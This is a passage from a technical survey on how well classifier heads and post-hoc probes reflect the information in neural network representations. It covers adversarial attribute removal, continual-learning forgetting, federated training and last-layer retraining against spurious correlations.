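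| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 135° | −0.71 | 0.71 | 24.0% | 76.0% |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | 50% (score always zero) | 84.1% |

The second half of the turn repeats these accuracies with the signs of $a$ and $w$ reversed. Over a full turn the adversary averages exactly 50%, and the probe averages about 73%. The attribute is missing only at the two instants when $a$ passes through zero.

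In this model the adversary's accuracy swings widely, while Elazar and Goldberg's adversary stayed close to 50%. Adding dimensions removes the discrepancy. Suppose there are 300 such pairs, starting at unrelated points on their circles, and the adversary adds up their scores. At any moment, the correct evidence from some pairs mostly cancels the wrong evidence from others. If the 300 values of $a$ together form a vector of length 1, the adversary's accuracy typically stays within two points of 50%, while a new linear probe would always score 84.1%.

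The same circling occurs in generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. In *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) simplify a GAN to this same two-number game. They prove that if both numbers update at once, as with a gradient-reversal layer, every step multiplies $a^2 + w^2$ by $1 + h^2$, so the pair spirals outward. For $h = 0.1$, one revolution takes about 63 steps and widens the radius by 37%. If the numbers update alternately instead, the pair stays bounded but still does not converge. The proof uses exact gradients, so the randomness of the batches is not the cause.

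Simultaneous updates fail to converge on such games, a result that *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) traces to a 1983 book by Nemirovski and Yudin. *Training GANs with Centripetal Acceleration* (2019) reports that GAN training often cycles in practice too. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) proves that cycles and near-returns to the starting point occur in a class of games whose payoffs are neither convex nor concave, which brings the theory somewhat closer to neural networks.

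One remedy is extrapolation, which computes where the next step would lead and then updates from the current point with the gradient found there. Gidel and colleagues prove that in this game extrapolation multiplies $a^2 + w^2$ by $1 - h^2 + h^4$ at each step. This factor is below 1 for any $h$ below 1, so the attribute does disappear.

However, the model leaves out the heavy penalty that cross-entropy gives an adversary for confident mistakes. If noise makes the two groups overlap, this penalty pulls $w$ towards zero, and near the origin small steps then lead the pair inwards to $a = 0$. Without overlap, cross-entropy gives the same circle. The circle is therefore possible, but whether it happened with the tweets is an empirical question.

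### Does the circle fit the tweets?

Elazar and Goldberg tried several indirect tests, but they did not record how the adversary's weights moved relative to the encoder, which would have been the direct test.

They trained the adversary alone for some epochs before letting its reversed gradient reach the encoder, but this gave no improvement over their other methods. We would expect this from the circle, because $w$ grows by $ha$ at every step while $a$ stays fixed, so the pair starts out on a larger circle once the encoder begins to respond.

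Elazar and Goldberg also reset the adversary's weights to new random values every few epochs, again with no improvement. If the pair were only circling, resets should help. Setting $w$ to zero leaves the pair on a circle of radius $|a|$, which is never larger than the old radius. If resets come at random points of the turn, each one halves the radius on average (geometric mean), so repeated resets should remove the attribute. Their failure is evidence against circling as the whole explanation, but weak evidence, since a reset network gets random weights instead of zeros and Elazar and Goldberg give no figures for these attempts.

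The two-number game also doesn't easily explain why several adversaries work better than one. In that game, extra adversaries all respond to the same $a$ and only make the two numbers cycle faster. In the experiments, five adversaries worked better than one in all three balanced comparisons. This fits Elazar and Goldberg's reason for trying several, that different adversaries could pick up different aspects of the representation. A tweet can reveal its author's group through many words and constructions, and one adversary may pick up only some of them at a time.

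Elazar and Goldberg found some support for this in the vocabulary. Using ten adversarially trained encoders and ten probes, they compared tweets that nearly all the probes classified alike with tweets on which the probes split evenly. The words found only in the first group were significantly rarer in the training data. They suggest that rare words got too few updates for adversarial training to change them. Most of the leak came from the LSTM, though. When they combined the word vectors of one encoder with the LSTM of another, the probe scored 67.8% with a leaky LSTM and guarded word vectors, and 59.3% with a guarded LSTM and leaky word vectors.

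Elazar and Goldberg also tested whether overfitting was the explanation. The encoder and adversary might have removed the attribute only from the training tweets, in which case a probe would fail on those tweets. They fitted probes on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the other 10%, where accuracies ranged from 58.1% to 64.3%. The attribute was therefore still decodable from tweets on which the adversary had trained.

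The remaining explanation is that the adversary did not keep up with its encoder. Circling could cause this, and so could an attribute spread over many weak cues. The experiments do not distinguish between the two.

### The objection from new samples

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which Elazar co-wrote, questions what Elazar and Goldberg's probe had detected. The paper distinguishes three kinds of correlation that a probe can use: those that hold in most contexts, those that hold only in a particular sample or domain, and pure accidents of a finite data set. Elazar and Goldberg had tested their probe on a random subset of the same collection, which could not show which kind it used.

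Barrett and colleagues repeated the gender and age experiments with the original code and held out 10,000 sentences by authors who did not appear in the training data. Then they took the probes, without refitting them, to other collections:

| Test data | Age, no adversary | Age, adversary | Gender, no adversary | Gender, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection, new authors | 67.86% | 53.45% | 56.79% | 53.74% |
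| Same collection, shuffled labels | 50.13% | 50.32% | 49.50% | 50.00% |
| New tweets by 100 authors | – | – | 50.92% | 52.57% |
| Another set of labelled tweets | – | – | 51.63% | 50.74% |
| Blogs | 50.63% | 55.12% | 50.85% | 49.95% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.03% | 50.26% | 50.44% | 49.28% |
| Other social media | 50.32% | 50.16% | 50.34% | 48.34% |

On data from outside the original collection, the probes' accuracy is almost always close to 50%. The main exception is age in blogs, where the probe on the adversarially trained encoder reached 55.12%. Barrett and colleagues also asked 28 people to guess the author's gender for the ten sentences that the probes had classified most confidently in each condition. These people's ratings did not differ significantly between male and female authors. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the probes relied on patterns specific to one sample, and that such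 patterns would not bias the model's decisions on new data.

This is a serious objection to the claim that the encoders represented gender or age in any general sense, but a weaker objection to the finding about adversaries. Probes on encoders trained *without* an adversary also failed on the new collections, so the failure is not evidence that adversarial training worked. The adversary and the probe also used the same sample. Even if the only cues were peculiar to that sample, the adversary was meant to detect them, and it performed at chance while the probe found them. Barrett and colleagues themselves call their results "orthogonal" to the main contribution of the earlier paper, which was to show that adversarial debiasing does not always remove bias.

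The objection is also limited because it covers only gender and age. The largest leak, 63.1%, and the result on 166,000 unseen tweets were both for race. Nobody retested the race results on a separate collection, and since the race labels depended partly on wording, one would expect those results to carry over better than the ones for gender and age. Barrett and colleagues also did not fit new probes on the new collections. A probe trained on tweets may fail on hotel reviews because the same information is arranged differently there.

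### Later comparisons

In *PASS*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared six adversarial methods in this way, testing each with its own adversary and with a classifier trained afterwards. They used motion-sensor recordings of people's activities. The methods alter each recording to hide the person's gender and identity but keep the activity recognisable, and the altered recording serves as the representation. A classifier scores 0% if it does no better than guessing the most common class, and 100% if it does as well as a classifier trained on the original recordings.

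| Attribute | Adversary trained with the method | New classifier trained afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.0–18.2% | 56.0–65.7% |
| Identity | 0.0–7.3% | 30.8–49.8% |

The ranges do not overlap, and the new classifier needed only a set of altered recordings with labels. Unlike the probe in the tweet experiment, it may not have had the same architecture as the adversary, so some of the difference may come from a stronger family of classifiers. The score also counts any result worse than guessing as zero, so an adversary that was reliably wrong would get the same score as one that had found nothing.

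Hafsati and Loughzali (2026), in *Multi-Party Backchannel Prediction*, trained a model to predict when a listener in a meeting will say something like "mm-hm", and used gradient reversal to remove the listener's identity from its representation. They warn that the adversary's accuracy can fall towards chance while identity remains recoverable. Instead of using that accuracy as a measure, they trained a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary on the frozen representation. Chance accuracy for the 146 listeners is 0.69%.

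| Strongest $\lambda$ during training | New classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (no adversary) | 69.9% |
| 0.1 | 68.6% |
| 0.5 | 66.0% |
| 1.0 | 55.1% |

The test recordings had the same people as the training recordings but came from different meetings. This partly answers the objection from new samples, because a pattern peculiar to one training meeting would not have helped on the test recordings. Stronger removal of identity information also made the main prediction slightly worse, and Hafsati and Loughzali conclude that the cues for identity and for backchannels overlap.

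One obvious fix is to train the adversary harder. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) did this with a network that predicts the age of mice from gene activity. They wanted its representation to contain no information about the animal's sex, the tissue, the sequencing platform or the source data set. At every training step, they updated the adversary five times with the encoder frozen, because a weak adversary would miss information that remained. They then updated the encoder twice with the adversary frozen, and finished with an update for predicting age.

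The adversary's loss rose and levelled off, and the correlation between its predictions and the true attributes fell during training, which are the usual signs that adversarial training has worked. But when Paul and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to the stored representations, it still recovered the attributes well above a baseline with shuffled labels. Its accuracy mostly declined as they increased the strength of the adversarial term, but not steadily, and the attributes remained recoverable. They measured the adversary by correlation and the probe by balanced accuracy, so the size of the gap between the two is unknown.

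In the two-number game, extra updates for the adversary stretch the circle into an ellipse but do not stop the circling. Paul and colleagues offer two other reasons. One is that an attribute may be related to age in the data, so the encoder cannot discard it without losing accuracy on the main task. This can explain why the information stays, but an adversary that kept up with the encoder would still predict it. The second is limited adversary capacity, which *SISER* also gives as a cause of incomplete removal. That explanation fits poorly here, because the adversary was a multilayer network and the probe that succeeded was linear.

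Tran (2026) reports in *Decodable but Not Accessible* that after domain-adversarial training on photographs of skin lesions, new classifiers could still tell which of two collections an image came from, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.81. This was possible even though the representation had only 16 numbers and the training had targeted this difference. Tran does not compare this result with the adversary's own score, so it shows that removal was incomplete, but not that the two measurements disagree.

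*SISER* proposes a different target for the encoder: making the adversary's output uniform over all speakers. This works better in the two-number game. A uniform output there means a score of zero, so the encoder can lower $(aw)^2/2$ instead of $aw$. Its update becomes $a \leftarrow a - hw^2a$, which, with small steps, shrinks $a$ towards zero without overshooting. With more dimensions, however, the output can be uniform merely because the attribute lies at right angles to the adversary's current weights, so testing whether the representation still contains the attribute requires a new probe.

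*LEACE* erases information with a closed-form calculation, so the encoder doesn't have to be trained against an adversary. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) used it to erase people's identities from representations of brain recordings. A linear probe's accuracy fell to chance in all 12 cases, but a nonlinear probe still recovered some identity information, much as He and colleagues had found with photographs.

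## Heads that lag behind a changing representation

An adversary head fails because training optimizes the encoder to make it fail. Many other heads fail even though no one intends it, because their weights do not fit the encoder's current representation. Some have not yet learned to use the information in that representation, and others stopped learning while the encoder kept changing.

### Answers that the output layer does not give yet

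In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained small transformers of up to 151 million weights on eight tasks, such as copying digits and adding numbers. Billa saved each model every 100 steps early in training. Billa dated a skill to the first step at which the model solved at least half of the test problems, provided it stayed at that level for three checkpoints. For every model size except the largest, Billa also trained a linear probe to predict the next character of the correct answer from the last layer's hidden states.

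At the last checkpoint before each skill appeared, the probe scored far higher than the model. These are the figures for four tasks in the smallest model:

| Task | Model: whole answers right | Probe: single characters right |
|---|---|---|
| Copy five digits | 0% | 81% |
| Add two 2-digit numbers | 43% | 75% |
| Multiply a 1-digit by a 2-digit number | 44% | 76% |
| Say whether six bits have odd or even parity | 49% | 87% |

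Billa points out that the two columns measure different things. The sums have two or three digits. A reader that gets each digit right 75% of the time, with independent errors, would get 56% of the two-digit sums and 42% of the three-digit ones entirely right, so the model's 43% is hardly a shortfall.

The parity task has a worse problem, because its answer is the word ODD or EVEN, spelled letter by letter. If the probe's score averages over all the letters, a probe that guesses the first letter and then spells the word correctly gets six letters in seven right, or 86%. In that case, the 87% is no evidence that the hidden states contain the parity. Billa also warns that on some tasks the probe scores high even when the model's weights are random.

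Copying is better evidence of a lag. If errors were independent, 81% accuracy per digit would make about 35% of the five-digit answers fully correct, but the model produced none. The lag was short, though, since the model passed 50% at the next checkpoint, 100 steps later. The model's output layer was also more constrained than the probe. In these transformers, it shares its weights with the vectors that represent the input characters, so training cannot fit it to the hidden states alone.

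### A head that learns too slowly

Billa's experiment does not show why an output layer would lag behind information that a linear classifier can find, but *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment* (Reddy, Sabatini and Safaai, 2026) isolates one cause. Direct feedback alignment is a training method that interests neuroscientists. It sends the output error straight to every hidden layer through fixed random matrices, whereas ordinary training sends the error back to the encoder through the head's current weights.

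Reddy and colleagues used it to train a network with three hidden layers on the MNIST handwritten digits. The network has ten independent outputs, one per digit, and each starts near 50%. Each digit makes up only about 10% of the images, so every output is on average about 40 points too high. The random matrices turn this shared error into a constant push on each hidden unit. The units' values lie between −1 and 1, and the push drives many of them towards these limits, where they barely respond to differences between images. The last hidden layer then produces nearly parallel vectors for all images, and accuracy stays near chance for several hundred steps.

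The researchers froze the network at this point and, for comparison, at its random starting weights. They fitted a new linear classifier to each frozen representation by regularised least squares, which computes the best weights directly. They also continued training the network's own output layer for 3,000 small gradient steps.

| Classifier on the frozen representation | Random starting weights | After the collapse |
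|---|---|---|
| New linear classifier, least squares | 89.3% | 88.6% |
| Network's own output layer, 3,000 more steps | 63.4% | 20.0% |
| The same, with centred and rescaled features | 82.9% | 80.1% |

The collapse cost the least-squares classifier less than a point, but it nearly stopped the output layer from learning. The reason is the size of the features. Let a head compute the score $w\cdot h$. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $w$ by $-\eta(p-y)h$, so it changes the score for the same image by

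$$-\eta\,(p-y)\,\lVert h\rVert^2$$

Feature size therefore scales both the head's training step and the effect of that step, so learning speed varies with the square of feature size. After the collapse, the part of the representation that varies between images was 5.9 times smaller, and the head learned to tell images apart about 35 times more slowly, which matches the square of 5.9. Centring the features alone changed little, but also dividing them by their typical size removed almost all of the slowdown. For this test, the head was adjusted so that its initial predictions stayed the same.

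In terms of the earlier split of a classifier's excess loss, the best classifier in the family was about as good as before, but the head was much worse than that classifier. The 88.6% is not evidence that the network had learned anything about digits, because a linear classifier did slightly better when the network's weights were random.

The experiment also shows how a post-hoc probe can mislead. The output layer in the table's second row learned on a frozen encoder, as such a probe does. Someone who fitted a probe with the same learning rate and number of steps could easily have got a similar score and concluded that the collapse had destroyed the information. Freezing the encoder stops drift, but it does not guarantee that the classifier gets near its best weights. Rescaling the features helps, and so does an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, such as Adam. When Reddy and colleagues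 trained the whole network with Adam, its lasting improvement over guessing from class frequencies began after 117 steps instead of 537, even though the collapse was deeper.

### A head left behind

In continual learning, a network learns one task after another without access to the earlier data. Often, all tasks share one encoder and each task has its own head. While the network learns its second task, the first head gets no updates, but the encoder keeps changing. Accuracy on the first task usually drops sharply, and researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

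*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example of why the term "forgetting" can mislead. If later training only shuffles the order of the numbers in the representation, the old head multiplies each number by a weight meant for another, and its accuracy collapses. But shuffling the head's weights in the same way would restore every prediction exactly.

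They therefore proposed to measure "representation forgetting", the drop in accuracy of the best linear classifier, refitted at each stage on the old task's training data. In one experiment, they divided CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, into ten tasks of ten classes. They trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on the tasks in turn, with no measures against forgetting. The network scored 82.2% on the first task immediately after learning it. After all ten tasks, the original head scored 20.8% on the first task, where guessing gives 10%, and a refitted linear head scored 64.8%.

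The choice of measurement can change a conclusion about network design. With four times the width, the old head ended at 21.2%, almost the same as at the original width, but the refitted head reached 70.5%. Someone who measured only the old heads would conclude that width does nothing to reduce forgetting.

Davari and colleagues also probed a network layer by layer, before and after it trained on the second of two CIFAR-10 tasks. The accuracy of the head trained on the first task fell from about 85% to 63.6%. Probes on the first two of six blocks of layers improved by about one point, and the probe on the last block fell from 85.8% to 80.1%. Earlier work on the same setup found that the last block's representations before and after the second task had a similarity of only 0.22, where 1 means identical up to rotation and scaling. A representation can therefore change a lot without losing much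 linearly usable information.

### Translating new representations into old ones

Shuffling is a special case of a linear change, and the argument holds for all such changes that one can undo. Suppose that some matrix $A$ turns each new representation $h_{\text{new}}$ back into the old one. Then an old head with weights $W$ gives the scores

$$W h_{\text{old}} = W(A h_{\text{new}}) = (WA)\,h_{\text{new}}$$

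so a head with the weights $WA$ makes the old predictions from the new representation. Gu, Shim and Shkurti (2023), in *Preserving Linear Separability in Continual Learning by Backward Feature Projection*, use this fact during training. They penalise the encoder when no linear map leads from its new representations to the old ones, which leaves it free to rotate or stretch them and to use new directions for new classes.

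Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, use the same map to measure linear drift. After training on further tasks, they run the old task's training images through the old and new encoders and fit a linear map from the new representations to the old ones by minimising squared error. Then they apply the map to test images. Fitting it needs no class labels, and a classifier fitted before the later tasks can take its output as input without refitting. If that classifier works again, linear drift had caused its failure.

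They also wanted to know what happens to individual features. For this they trained a sparse autoencoder on the old representations, a network that rewrites each representation as a combination of a few features out of a large stock. Many such features respond to a recognisable pattern, such as penguins or brown furry objects. Filus and colleagues count a feature as active if its value exceeds its own average on at least 5% of the old task's images. They name five outcomes for a feature that was active before the later training:

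| Outcome | Test |
|---|---|
| Retained | Still active in the new representation |
| Seemingly deleted | No longer active in the new representation |
| Recovered | Seemingly deleted, but active again after the linear map |
| Decodable | Still inactive after the map, but a linear classifier can predict it from the new representation with an F1 score above zero |
| Lost | Inactive after the map, and the classifier's F1 score is zero |

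Filus and colleagues found no lost features across two image collections and four training methods. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a feature counts as lost only if the classifier's F1 score for it is zero. The F1 score combines how many of a feature's appearances the classifier finds with how many of its detections are correct, and it is zero only if the classifier never makes a correct detection. Even random guessing would usually score above zero. They acknowledge that the boundary is not absolute and that a very low score may mean hardly any recovery. They counted one feature with an F1 score of 0.28 as decodable.

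When CIFAR-10 was split into two tasks, the original head's accuracy on the first task fell from 93.3% to 66.9% under ordinary training. The map restored most of the accuracy lost by a linear probe fitted before the second task, but not all of it under three of the four training methods. In a sequence of ten tasks, the map recovered gradually less accuracy as tasks accumulated, both with ordinary training and with a method that rehearses stored examples.

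The exception was Learning without Forgetting, a method that penalises changes in the old heads' outputs while the network learns a new task. The original head's score fell only from 91.4% to 90.8%, and a linear map could undo almost all of the drift that did occur. This makes sense, because the penalty pushes the encoder to stay compatible with the old heads.

The simplest explanation for the accuracy that the linear map did not recover is that the encoder had lost some of the information that distinguished the old classes. That information could instead have survived in a form that no linear map can recover. But when Filus and colleagues tried a small nonlinear network as the translator, it did slightly worse than the linear map in most cases. This makes a simple nonlinear rearrangement less likely, although a larger translator with more data might recover something.

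### Heads averaged across clients

In the federated CIFAR-10 network described at the beginning, the clients trained the head along with the encoder, and the server averaged both. The head still performed far worse than a new probe when the clients' mixes of classes were very uneven.

The gradient may explain why the head suffers most. On a client without cat photographs, the correct value for the cat output is always 0, so every training step lowers the cat score. If most clients have few or no cats, averaging gives a head that rarely or never predicts "cat", even when the encoder separates cats from other animals. This would fit the network's accuracy of 0% on cats and deer.

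*Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* tests whether a little training can repair the head. The researchers froze the encoder and trained the existing head for five passes over 200 labelled photographs, 20 from each class. They did this for the pruned networks from the main experiment and for unpruned ones.

| Network and client data | Original head | Head after repair | New probe, all training data |
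|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned, even | 68.3% | 65.9% | 68.5% |
| Pruned, very uneven | 43.1% | 53.3% | 64.7% |
| Unpruned, even | 74.2% | 62.7% | 74.2% |
| Unpruned, very uneven | 49.9% | 60.7% | 65.8% |

The repair gained more than ten points in both uneven cases. In the pruned network, the repaired head was still 15 points below the evenly trained one. The probe reached 64.7% on the same frozen encoder, so 11.4 of those 15 points were lost because the repair used only 200 photographs and a short training run. The study takes the gap as a sign that the encoder has deteriorated too, but such damage can explain at most about four points. The damage could be larger in the unpruned network, whose probe stayed 8.4 points below the evenly trained one.

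The researchers also exchanged heads between the evenly and unevenly trained networks. The two encoders arrange their features differently, so the evenly trained head scored only 12.7% on the other encoder's raw representations. A linear translation raised this to 66.3%. For a fuller comparison, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder that can rewrite either network's representations in the other's layout:

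| Source of the representation | Evenly trained head | Unevenly trained head |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly trained encoder | 64.2% | 36.5% |
| Unevenly trained encoder | 59.0% | 40.5% |

Changing the head shifted the result by 18 points or more, while changing the encoder shifted it by about five. The autoencoder had trained on the same test images, without their labels, so these translations may look better than they would on new photographs.

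For every class, including cats and deer, the researchers also found a small part of the network that by itself classified virtually all of that class's photographs correctly. This result is weaker than it looks because the score counts only photographs of that class, so a part that labeled every photograph "cat" would score 100% on cats.

In the same study, a new linear probe scored lower than the original head on a ResNet trained on even data, at 54.0% against 59.7%. The probe could have had the head's weights, so it must have stopped well short of the best fit. Its 49.4% on the uneven version of this network, where the head scored 34.2%, therefore probably understates what a linear classifier could do there.

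### Did the old task leave anything behind?

A refitted head shows that the old classes are linearly decodable now. Many researchers have concluded from this that the network has retained what it learned from its old task. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, object that a probe might do nearly as well on a network never trained on that task. Photographs of dogs and trucks share edges, textures and shapes, so other tasks can teach an encoder much of what it needs to distinguish the old classes.

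They trained a ResNet-18 on 19 tasks in turn, each with five classes of photographs from a collection called MiniImageNet. Let $a_{\text{before}}$, $a_{\text{after}}$ and $a_{\text{later}}$ be the accuracy on one of these tasks just before the network trains on it, right after that training, and after some further tasks. One can measure all three with the task's own head or with a refitted one. The usual measure of forgetting is the absolute drop, $a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{later}}$. Hess and colleagues divide it by what the network had gained from the task in the first place:

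$$\text{relative forgetting} = \frac{a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{later}}}{a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}}}$$

The denominator differs greatly between the two kinds of head. Before the network has trained on a task, that task's own head is at chance, while a new linear classifier can already use features from earlier tasks. Some invented numbers for a task with five classes show the effect:

| | Before the task | Right after it | At the end | Absolute drop | Relative forgetting |
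|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own head | 20% | 85% | 25% | 60 points | 60/65 = 92% |
| Refitted head | 70% | 86% | 71% | 15 points | 15/16 = 94% |

The representation looks four times as robust as the output when measured by the absolute drop, but in relative terms both have lost nearly everything that the task added. Hess and colleagues found this pattern in their real data for all tasks except the first few, on which the refitted heads showed clearly less relative forgetting than the original heads.

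The first tasks differ from later ones because the encoder starts with random weights. On its first task, the encoder learns general features of photographs along with the details of five classes, and all of this counts as gain. Later tasks also need the general features, so the encoder keeps them or learns them again.

To test this explanation, Hess and colleagues trained a second network on the same sequence with one task, $j$, left out. They then subtracted its refitted accuracy on task $j$ from that of the full network:

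$$\text{EXC}_{i,j} = \text{LP}_{i,j}^{\,\text{with task } j} - \text{LP}_{i,j}^{\,\text{without task } j}$$

LP is the accuracy of a linear probe after task $i$, and the difference is the part of that accuracy that comes from training on task $j$ itself. For the sixth task, the difference fell from 13.2 points right after training to 1.0 point at the end of the sequence, a loss of about 92%. For the first task, it fell from 23.4 points to 0.1. The final difference was at most 2.3 points for any of the first nine tasks, and the uncertainties are too large to tell whether the small remaining differences are real.

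The 64.8% probe accuracy that Davari and colleagues measured on their first task is still good evidence that the final representation separates those ten classes fairly well, and that the old head's 20.8% was a poor guide to this. But it does not show that the network kept what it learned from those classes. To show that, one would need to compare it with the probe's accuracy on a network trained only on the other nine tasks. The linear map of Filus and colleagues needs the same control, because an encoder that was never trained on the old task might also allow a partial translation.

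In *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025) repeated the probing experiment on CIFAR-100 and found the same trend. Probe accuracy on the fifth task soon fell back to its level from before the network trained on that task.

A difference of zero means that the full network has no advantage over one that never saw the task. But the comparison cannot show whether the full network kept the shared features or lost them and relearned them from later tasks. That distinction matters for a theory of forgetting, but not for someone who only wants to use the representation.

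Hess and colleagues found that a network trained with Learning without Forgetting kept some information specific to the sixth task, so forgetting is not inevitable on this measure. This agrees with the nearly complete recovery that Filus and colleagues saw with the same method.

Hess and colleagues also estimated how much the lost features would have helped on a new task. They stored a copy of the ordinary network after every task, joined the copies' representations into one long vector and fitted a linear probe to it for a twentieth task that no copy had been trained on. This probe scored 36.5 points higher than a probe on a random encoder, while a probe on the final network alone scored 24.9 points higher. Most of the advantage over the final network remained after they compressed the long vector to the original length, so the extra length accounts for little of it.

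## Final layers that ignore or suppress features the network still has

The heads in the continual-learning and federated experiments performed badly because their weights did not suit the encoder. Even a head that suits its encoder and reaches a low training loss can be a poor guide to the encoder's features. This happens when the training data contain a shortcut that leaves the head with little need for other features, or when someone deliberately trains a finished network to stop predicting a class.

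### Birds and backgrounds

Researchers made the Waterbirds dataset by pasting birds onto pictures of land or water. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the bird. The two matching groups have 3,498 and 1,057 images, and the two mismatched groups have only 184 and 56. A network can therefore classify most of the training images by the background alone. Researchers call the background a spurious feature and the bird the core feature. They judge a network by its worst-group accuracy, which is its lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

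Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8%, but rose to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. A network trained only on birds with grey backgrounds scored only slightly higher, at 95.5%. Another network, trained without any images that mismatched bird and background, scored 38.4% on ordinary test images and 94% on grey ones.

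The encoder evidently represented the birds well, but evidence from the background could outweigh evidence from the bird in the final scores. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for an image was roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

A simple model in *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023) shows why ordinary training gives the shortcut so much weight. Let the label be a number $y$. The core feature $c$ equals $y$ apart from an error with variance $\eta_c^2$, and the shortcut $s$ equals $y$ apart from an independent error with variance $\eta_s^2$. A head that predicts $\alpha c + (1-\alpha)s$ has an error variance of

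$$\alpha^2\eta_c^2 + (1-\alpha)^2\eta_s^2, \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \qquad \alpha = \frac{\eta_s^2}{\eta_c^2+\eta_s^2}$$

Unless the core feature $c$ predicts the label perfectly, the head that best fits the training data also uses the shortcut. If the two features are equally noisy, the head gives each half the weight. This head makes large errors on new data where the shortcut no longer tracks the label, even though $c$ is as informative as before.

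### Retraining the last layer

The remedy that Kirichenko and colleagues propose is a linear probe that stays in the network as its new head:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on all the training data.

2. Freeze the encoder and throw the head away.

3. Make a small labelled set in which all groups are equally common. The researchers used validation data, keeping every example from the smallest group and drawing the same number from each of the others.

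4. Fit a new linear head to this set by logistic regression, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. One half of the validation data serves to choose the strength of the penalty, and the final fit uses all of it.

5. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

They tried this on two image collections and two text collections. The text encoders were BERT models.

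| Data and task | Shortcut | Worst group, old head | Worst group, new head | Mean, old head | Mean, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: kind of bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA: blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI: whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or neither | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
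| CivilComments: toxic comment or not | Mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

These worst-group results are close to the 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9% reached by Group DRO, which trains the entire network with extra weight on the groups it handles worst.

Mean accuracy fell in all four cases. This average weights each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually works, so a head that relies less on the shortcut loses accuracy on the common groups. The old head was better for data like its own, unlike the federated network's head, which was poor even on the data it had trained on. When there is a shortcut, the best head depends on the mix of examples, and the probe was fitted to a balanced mix while the old head was not. The probe's higher worst-group score still shows that the encoder had kept usable information about the bird or the hair.

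*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) examines what retraining the last layer changes in small networks. The networks classified strings of +1s and −1s. In one version, the core feature, which determined the label, was the product of ten particular entries, and the shortcut was the product of four others. The networks' neurons split into two groups, one for each feature, and the shortcut neurons remained even after the network had learned the core feature. Retraining the last layer helped mainly by reducing the weights on the shortcut neurons.

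Some biases lie at least partly outside the head. ImageNet classifiers tend to rely on texture more than shape. On images where the two conflict, a standard ResNet-50 followed the shape in 21.4% of cases. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining its last layer on images with altered textures, but training a whole network on such images gave 81.4%.

### When a new last layer does not help

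A new head can only use what the encoder has learned, and a very reliable shortcut can stop the encoder from learning the core feature. Suppose there are two classes and the shortcut indicates the right one in a share $\lambda$ of the training examples. A head that has learned to use only the shortcut gives the indicated class probability $\lambda$. Its error is then $1-\lambda$ on the examples where the shortcut is right and $\lambda$ on the others, which averages to

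$$\lambda(1-\lambda) + (1-\lambda)\lambda = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)$$

The gradient that trains the encoder to represent the core feature is proportional to the error, which is one half on every example before training. Learning the shortcut reduces the error, so Qiu and colleagues calculate that it multiplies this gradient by $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the fraction of examples on which the shortcut is right. The factor is 0.19 for a shortcut that is right 95% of the time, 0.04 at 99% and zero at 100%.

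Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments with two-part images fit this fairly well. The top half of each image showed the shortcut, a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed the core feature, which was another digit, an item of clothing or a photograph of a car or truck. When the shortcut was always right in training, the networks' worst-group accuracy was 0%. Logistic regression on the representation still recovered the digits and clothing well, but cars and trucks much less well. When the shortcut was right 99% or 95% of the time, the regression recovered all three. Even at 100%, the representation may contain an easy core feature because the encoder learns some of it before the shortcut brings the error close to zero.

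Noise in the core feature is another obstacle. In an extreme case of the linear model, the encoder outputs only the number $h = \alpha c + (1-\alpha)s$. A new head can rescale $h$ but cannot separate its two parts. Suppose $c$ has variance 1, the shortcut's noise has variance 0.1, and $s$ consists only of this noise on the new data. If the core noise has variance 0.01, then $\alpha$ is 0.91, and the rescaled $h$ accounts for 99.9% of the variance of $c$. If the core noise has variance 0.9, then $\alpha$ is 0.1, and $h$ accounts for only 11%, because scaling up the small core part also scales up the shortcut's noise.

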